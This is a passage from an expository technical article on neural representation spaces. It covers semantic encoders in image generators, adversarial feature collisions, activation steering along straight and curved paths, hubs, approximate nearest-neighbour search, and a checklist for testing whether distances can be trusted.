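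In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the VAE's encoder with a frozen vision model and trained only a new decoder. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of images with real photographs using an image classifier's representations. A lower FID is better. The generation scores in the table are from early in training, before further improvements.

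| Encoder | Linear probe | FID of reconstructions | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE, a standard VAE | 8.0% | 0.62 | 7.13 |
| MAE | 68.0% | 0.16 | 16.14 |
| SigLIP2 | 79.1% | 0.53 | 6.69 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 4.81 |

MAE gave the best reconstructions but the worst generated images, partly because its decoder worked poorly with imperfect codes. When Zheng and colleagues trained the decoders on slightly noisy codes, MAE's generation score improved to 8.38, but DINOv2's was still better at 4.28. Their final DINOv2-based generator scored 1.51, or 1.13 with guidance, which steers each step away from a weaker model's prediction.

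*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 27 encoders. When the generator worked directly in the encoder's space, encoders with higher linear-probe accuracy tended to produce better images, with a correlation of 0.81. *PixelDiT2* (2026) distinguishes this role from a second one, in which the generator keeps its VAE code and is trained to match its internal activations to the encoder's. In that second role, more accurate encoders tended to give slightly worse images. Image quality was better predicted by how strongly the similarity between patches depended on their distance within the image, with a correlation of 0.89.

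FID may favour semantic encoders because it compares images in a classifier's representation space. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement in six spaces. Their generator scored best in five of them, with a tenth of its competitors' training. In the sixth, MAE's, a generator using a VAE code scored better (2.52 against 2.67). The ranking therefore depends partly on which representations we use to measure distance.

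On GenEval, which tests whether images generated from text show the requested objects correctly, Singh and colleagues' generator scored 62.4 after initial training, compared with 41.7 for one using a VAE. After fine-tuning, the gap narrowed, with scores of 82.7 and 78.3. A semantic encoder may therefore speed up a generator's learning more than it improves the final result.

Good neighbours aren't always necessary for good generated images. With blocks of four vectors instead of 16, Calvo-González and colleagues' learned map reduced k-NN accuracy from 76.0% to 72.2%. With guidance, the FID was 1.09, compared with 1.08 for the original grid, and generation was 3.7 times as fast. Without guidance, the FID worsened from 1.53 to 3.00. Averaging the vectors preserved k-NN accuracy. Its FID was better than the learned map's without guidance (1.70 compared with 3.00) but worse with guidance (1.29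 compared with 1.09).

### What reconstruction keeps

A classifier can discard the colour of the sky or the position of an elephant's trunk, but an autoencoder has to preserve as many such details as its code allows. In Calvo-González and colleagues' experiment with blocks of 16, the map that damaged the neighbours gave better reconstructions than averaging did (an FID of 0.41 versus 1.81).

Semantic encoders can lose details that generators need. *DC-SAE* (2026) found that a heavily compressed semantic code reconstructed images poorly, and added a second encoder, which works on pixels, to restore local detail. Singh and colleagues found many of the missing details in the semantic encoder's earlier layers. Summing the last 23 layers of DINOv3, instead of using only the final one, greatly improved reconstruction and barely changed linear-probe accuracy (85.2% against 85.4%). In generated videos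 with a moving camera, using several layers also reduced flickering, such as changes in the number of windows on a building between frames.

Keeping more pixel detail doesn't always help with tasks that depend on location. When Calvo-González and colleagues tested their codes on labelling image regions and estimating depth, averaging did better than the map learned for reconstruction in three of four comparisons. The exception was region labelling with blocks of 16, where the learned map scored 38.6 and averaging scored 36.8.

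Which neighbours are better depends on what we want to find. For other photographs of elephants, DINOv2's representations are a better choice than a pixel autoencoder's. But if we want frames from the same video, or photographs with the same lighting and composition, the minivan at noon may match the elephant at noon better than the elephant at dusk does. ImageNet's k-NN test counts that match as an error because its labels record only the object.

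## What local search in a representation space depends on

Local search methods start at a point in a representation space and examine or move to nearby points. Retrieval, as in the AlexNet elephant example, is one such method. These methods have different uses, but they rely on similar assumptions about what nearness means.

### Four methods and their assumptions

An online shop can use CLIP to turn every product photograph into a vector. When a customer types "red handbag", CLIP turns the phrase into a vector too, and the shop shows the products whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the phrase's vector.

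A similar lookup can detect unusual inputs. Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals, and we have stored its representations of many such photographs. We score each new photograph by averaging the distances from its representation to the three nearest stored ones, so distances of 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3. If 95% of animal photographs score below 5, we would flag a photograph of a bus that scores 9.

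Chemists can search for better molecules with an autoencoder trained on the written formulas of known ones. A second network predicts a property, such as solubility, from the autoencoder's code for a molecule. The search starts at the code of a known drug, takes a small step in the direction that raises predicted solubility fastest, and decodes the new point into a formula. After many steps, a chemist tests the best candidates.

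Steering changes a language model's output by changing its activations. To push a model from answering "Monday" towards "Thursday", we average its activations over questions whose answer is Monday, do the same for questions whose answer is Thursday, and subtract the Monday average from the Thursday average to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations for a new question should make "Thursday" more likely, and we can scale it to make the effect stronger or weaker.

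All four methods assume that nearby points share the property we want. Molecule search and steering also visit points that didn't come from any input, so they assume that the network could have produced such points from a real input. Any method with a fixed threshold or step size assumes that a given distance means the same thing everywhere in the space.

### Whether close points share the property

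Images designed so that their nearest neighbors don't share their meaning are rare in a collection of ordinary photographs, but a shop that lets sellers upload pictures can't assume they will be rare in its own collection.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that such inputs are easy to make. They altered a source photograph until its representation nearly matched that of an unrelated guide photograph, as Salman and colleagues later did with CLIP. No colour value could change by more than 10 on a scale of 255, so the edited picture still looked like the source. The edited picture and the guide form a feature collision.

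The table shows how often the edited picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in a late layer, based on 100 pairs per network. CaffeNet is a near copy of AlexNet.

| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on places | 91% | 100% |

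A distance-based detector would probably miss these pictures too. Sabour and colleagues scored each edited picture by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours, excluding the guide, and ranked that score among the scores of pictures in the guide's class. The edited picture's rank typically differed from the guide's by about 6 percentage points in CaffeNet, and by less in the other networks. The edited pictures also showed nothing unusual in two further tests that compared them with the guide's other neighbours.

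The noise-like images that Feather and colleagues made to match a photograph's activations are another example of very different inputs with close representations. Beyond image classifiers, people also struggled to recognise images made from the late stages of networks trained without labels, and sounds made from the late stages of speech-recognition networks. Training image networks on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not help.

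One reply is that these failures come from ordinary training, and that adversarial training can reduce them. This method minimises

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for an image $x$ with label $y$. Each step looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to classify the changed image correctly.

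In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues repeated the matching experiment on ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training. The edited image still looked like the source under ordinary training, but under adversarial training it came to resemble the target whose representation it matched. When the researchers limited how far the pixels could move, the adversarially trained network's representation got close to the target's only when the limit was far larger than the changes used in training. They concluded that close representations in such networks may require similar content.

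Engstrom and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. Feather and colleagues later tested it with human participants and found that adversarial training made the matched images easier to recognise, though they remained harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not help.

Networks that were more resistant to adversarial changes did not reliably produce more recognisable images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was 0.31, too weak to rule out chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, yet people recognised one network's images much better than the other's. Some aspect of adversarial training helps, but a network's resistance to attack poorly predicts whether nearby points in its representation space share meaning.

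A second network can detect many of these failures. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of the edited pictures on average, but usually did not give them the guide's label. Feather and colleagues found that people had most trouble with images that other networks also failed to recognise. These results suggest that many collisions are specific to one network.

Dissimilar inputs can also end up close together without a deliberate attack. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives up and down a hill. The representations of the car's positions formed a nearly closed curve. The left wall and the goal are far apart on the hill, but both look distinctive, and the network gave them neighbouring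 representations. A search for positions near one end of the track could therefore return positions at the other end.

### Whether the network could produce the points in between

A language model accepts only finitely many prompts, so only finitely many points in its activation space come from real text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely moves an activation to a point that no prompt produces. Their theorems cover steering vectors computed as differences of averages, and "almost surely" means with probability one over the model's random starting weights. Even if someone chooses a vector that makes the steered activation exactly match another prompt's at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

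However, the theorem concerns only exact matches. Real activations are isolated points, so almost every location fails to match one exactly, even a location a billionth of a unit away. The theorem therefore doesn't tell us whether steered activations are far from real ones. Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in three models and found no close match, but they could try only a tiny share of possible prompts. The model's output may also be easier to match than its activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that adding text to a prompt could almost perfectly reproduce the effect of a steering vector for answering in German.

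How the network behaves at these unfamiliar points matters more to a user than whether an exact match exists. *Mapping the semantic void II*, an online research post, describes an experiment on GPT-J, an older language model. The experimenter moved from one word's embedding to another's in ten equal steps and prompted the model for a typical definition at each point. The table shows the path from "radio" to "laundry", with each point's distance from the average of all token embeddings.

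| Share of the path | Distance from average | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30% | 1.03–0.80 | A broadcast medium that uses electromagnetic waves |
| 40–50% | 0.76–0.75 | Other definitions related to broadcasting |
| 60% | 0.77 | A place where people buy or sell things |
| 70% | 0.82 | A place where clothes are washed |
| 80–90% | 0.89–0.97 | To wash with water |
| 100% | 1.07 | To wash or clean clothes |

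The experiment covered every pair from a set of ten words. The definition usually switched from one word's meaning to the other's about halfway between them, often abruptly. Blends were rare, although one point between "Laos" and "trumpet" gave the definition of an instrument used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. Some points gave definitions unrelated to either word, such as that of a place to drink and socialise between "London" and "radio".

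Distances from the average embedding help explain why the middle of a path is unusual. About 95% of GPT-J's token embeddings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the average. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$. "Radio" and "laundry" are almost perpendicular when measured from the average, so their midpoint, at 0.75, lies well inside the shell that contains nearly all real tokens.

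### Stable regions and sudden changes

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the points between the activations of whole prompts. They took the last token's activations after the first layer for two prompts, $A$ and $B$, and replaced $A$ with points on the line between them. They then measured the change in the model's last-layer activations:

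$$d(\alpha)=\bigl\|F(A)-F\bigl(A+\alpha(B-A)\bigr)\bigr\|,$$

where $F$ stands for the rest of the network and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1.

In one pair of prompts about a house at the end of a street, one prompt ended in "was very" and the other in "was in", so they required different next words. As $\alpha$ increased, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. For more similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions and suggest that similar prompts share a region.

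They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages in models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models showed an almost steady change. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

The charts comparing similar and dissimilar prompts show each change as a share of its final size, so a steady change between "mist" and "dust" may be small in absolute terms.

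Inside a stable region, small errors in a point's position do little harm. But someone who gradually strengthens a steering vector may see almost no effect and then a sudden change. If the decoder in a molecule search behaves the same way, many steps could decode to the same formula before one produces a very different formula, so the output would not be a reliable measure of progress.

Steering is often not very local. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation it changes. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, adding the vector turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. Stronger steering also tends to make text less fluent. A diffusion model trained on activations moved steered activations back towards natural ones, which improved the balance between fluency and the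 strength of the desired concept.

### Straight and curved paths

A straight line can leave the region of real activations even when its endpoints are closely related. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven days of the week form a loop, like the months in word embeddings. Suppose the loop is a perfect circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is about 0.8 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.2 from Saturday, so no day is clearly closest. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, those distances are about 0.45 and 2.

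Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved and straight paths. They asked a model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For each pair of answers, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either the curve or a straight line, and recorded the probability the model gave each answer.

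Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Straight paths often made it jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes made words other than days more probable than any day.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers compared each steered distribution $p$ with the closest distribution $q$ on a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs:

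$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}.$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they overlap less. The table gives each path's total, averaged over pairs of answers. Lower values indicate a more natural path.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight paths scored 2.8 times as high. Part of the curve's advantage follows from the method, since the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A reverse experiment avoids this problem. The researchers chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted curve as a target. In all four tasks, the resulting paths were closer to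 the curve than a straight line was. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation along its main directions, compared with 42% for a straight line.

The car simulation gave similar results. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, the company behind this work, describes straight paths that cross empty regions where the predicted picture becomes garbled. Some paths also pass close to the representation of another valid position, and the car suddenly appears in that position.

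The straight and curved paths end at the same point, so the choice between them matters most when a move stops partway. It matters less when the move is short. On the ideal circle of weekdays, the curved route from Monday to Tuesday is only 3% longer than the straight one, but the route from Monday to Thursday is 38% longer. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent personalities, uses the ratio of curved to straight length to predict when following a curve will help. Where the space was nearly flat, the two paths almost coincided.

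*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) shows that a curve fitted through the averages can also leave the region of real activations. In one task, the curve overshot the model's natural outputs. A path learned from the activations without labels stayed closer to them.

Two other studies found curves beyond calendars and ages:

- In *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), a method that learned its own steering paths produced paths that bent sharply before heading in a different direction for each concept.
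- *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering a model's prediction of a number from an average of 300 towards 700. On a straight path, the prediction was much too spread out by the time its average reached 500. Following the curve kept the spread about right.

Another reason to keep a molecule search close to known molecules is that the network that predicts solubility learned from them, so its errors will usually be larger farther away. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 near known molecules and 1 far from them, and we pick the highest of 1,000 predictions. Even if all the candidates are equally soluble, that prediction will be too high by about 0.3 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A search that maximises the prediction will therefore tend to move towards places where the prediction is too high.

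### Whether a distance means the same everywhere

The GPT-J experiment also shows how much the effect of a move depends on its direction. When the experimenter moved the embedding of "broccoli" straight outwards, the model still defined it as a vegetable at 145 units from the average. But between "radio" and "laundry", a move of about three-quarters of a unit changed the topic. One likely reason is that the model's layers rescale vectors before processing them, which removes most of the effect of length.

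Curvature also distorts distances. Wurgaft and colleagues found that for representations of ages, straight-line distances between activations correlated at only 0.36 with distances between the model's outputs, compared with 0.999 for distances along the curve. For weekdays, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.99. The best steering direction can also vary across the space. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided a model's activations into clusters and found that the best direction for each cluster often differed substantially from the overall one.

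Training can leave some similarities arbitrary, as in the linear recommendation models, and separately trained networks agree less on distances than on neighbours. Even without these problems, distances are unintuitive in a space with many dimensions. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, point out that almost all pairs of random directions are nearly perpendicular. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt D$. With 1,000 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs are between 86 and 94 degrees apart, so an angle of 70 degrees is far smaller than expected by chance.

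Two points that are both close to a third in this sense may not be close to each other. "Glass" may be close to both "gin" and "silicate", which have little in common. If both are 70 degrees from "glass" and otherwise unrelated, the cosine of the angle between them is about $0.34^2\approx0.12$, which gives 83 degrees. After three steps of 70 degrees, each in a new direction, the angle from the starting point is about 88 degrees, and we could no longer distinguish the result from a random point. A search that moves from neighbour to neighbour should therefore compare each new point with the first one.

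### Hubs

Having many dimensions also produces hubs, which are points that are neighbours of very many others. In ResNet152, the image that appeared in the most neighbourhoods did so about 2,500 times as often as an average image.

Hubs can form because a point near the average of the whole collection is closer than usual to every other point at once. Suppose each vector has 1,000 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between two points is

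$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y.$$

For a typical $x$, the squared distance to other points $y$ averages $1000+1000=2000$, with a standard deviation of about 77. If one point has a squared length of 900 instead of 1,000, its expected squared distance from every typical point is 1,900. That is more than one standard deviation below the average, whichever typical point we search from. A central town on a map has no such advantage, because coastal towns have other coastal towns nearby.

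In a shop's product search, a hub is a product that appears in the results for many unrelated queries. In an anomaly detector, a hub can make an unusual photograph look familiar. Hubs can also form under cosine similarity if many vectors share a common direction. Subtracting the average vector before computing similarity removes one cause of hubs.

### Local dimension and approximate search

The local intrinsic dimension, which earlier helped to predict whether a token's neighbours were coherent, also affects how clearly the nearest points stand out. If the points around a query spread out evenly in $m$ dimensions, the number within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^m$. The distance to the tenth neighbour, as a share of the distance to the hundredth, is then

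$$\left(\frac{10}{100}\right)^{1/m}.$$

If points are spread evenly, the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 32% of the distance to the hundredth when the local dimension is 2, 89% when it is 20 and 98% when it is 100. At a local dimension of 100, an error of just over 2% in distance can therefore swap the two neighbours. A fixed distance threshold also includes very different numbers of points in different regions, so a detector may need a separate threshold for each class.

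Large collections add another source of error. Exact search compares a query with every stored vector, which takes too long for many applications. HNSW, a popular approximate method, links each vector to a small number of others, often 16. It starts at one vector and follows links towards the query, keeping a list of the best candidates so far, until it finds nothing closer. Elliott and Clark (2024) measured HNSW's recall, the share of the true ten nearest neighbours that it finds, in *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall in Hierarchical Navigable Small Worlds*.

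Recall on artificial vectors fell by about half as their intrinsic dimension rose towards the full dimension of the space. Recall also depended on the order in which vectors were added to the index. For one text model, adding the vectors with the highest local dimension first gave a recall of 85%, and the reverse order gave 73%. Elliott and Clark suggest that adding points with low local dimension first creates tight clusters with too few links between them.

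They found similar effects in two shops' product photographs, using CLIP vectors and search phrases written by GPT-4. The ranges below show how recall varied with the order in which they added the product categories.

| Catalogue | Recall with 10 candidates | Recall with 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 44–51% | 74–80% |
| Homewares | 67–69% | 91–92% |

With a short candidate list, the fashion search missed about half of the true nearest products. The two catalogues had almost the same overall dimension (442 and 439), so dimension does not explain why the homewares search did so much better. A poor search result may come from the index rather than the representation. Approximate search also moved some text models by up to three places in a ranking.

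### A test to run before trusting distances

Users of local search can check these assumptions by taking three measurements on a few hundred of their own inputs. The inputs need to be similar to those the method will be used on, and none can come from the network's training set.

1. Measure label agreement among the ten nearest neighbours, using exact search and the property that matters, which may be narrower than a class label. Compare the result with chance and with neighbours in the raw inputs. Count how often each point appears as a neighbour, too, since a few hubs can distort the average.
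2. Measure stability under small moves. Shift each representation by a tenth of the distance to its nearest neighbour, and check whether its neighbours and the network's output stay the same. Then repeat the test with larger moves, up to the largest step that the method will take.
3. Measure agreement across retrained models. Train the network again from different random weights, and compute mutual k-NN between the two versions on the same inputs.

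The second test should include some moves towards other real inputs, because random directions make it too easy. In 1,000 dimensions, a random move of 0.1 adds 0.01 to every neighbour's squared distance, which doesn't affect their order. The rest of the change varies between neighbours and is typically about 0.006 for one at a distance of 1. A move of 0.1 straight towards that neighbour lowers its squared distance by 0.19, about 30 times as much.

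With an autoencoder, we can also check each move by decoding the new point and encoding the result again. If this gives a point far from the one we decoded, the search has probably reached a point that the encoder would not produce from a real molecule.

Suppose nine of the ten nearest neighbours of an elephant photograph also show elephants, but only four of the ten are still neighbours after retraining. The network is then suitable for finding photographs of elephants, but not for deciding which elephant is most like the one in the original. If the neighbours stay the same after retraining but small moves in the representation space change the output abruptly, retrieval may work well while steering does not. If label agreement is high in some classes and low in others, using a single distance threshold for all of them is risky.

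When retraining costs too much, a second public model can replace the retrained one. The two models may also differ in data, objective or architecture, which makes low agreement harder to interpret and high agreement more reassuring.
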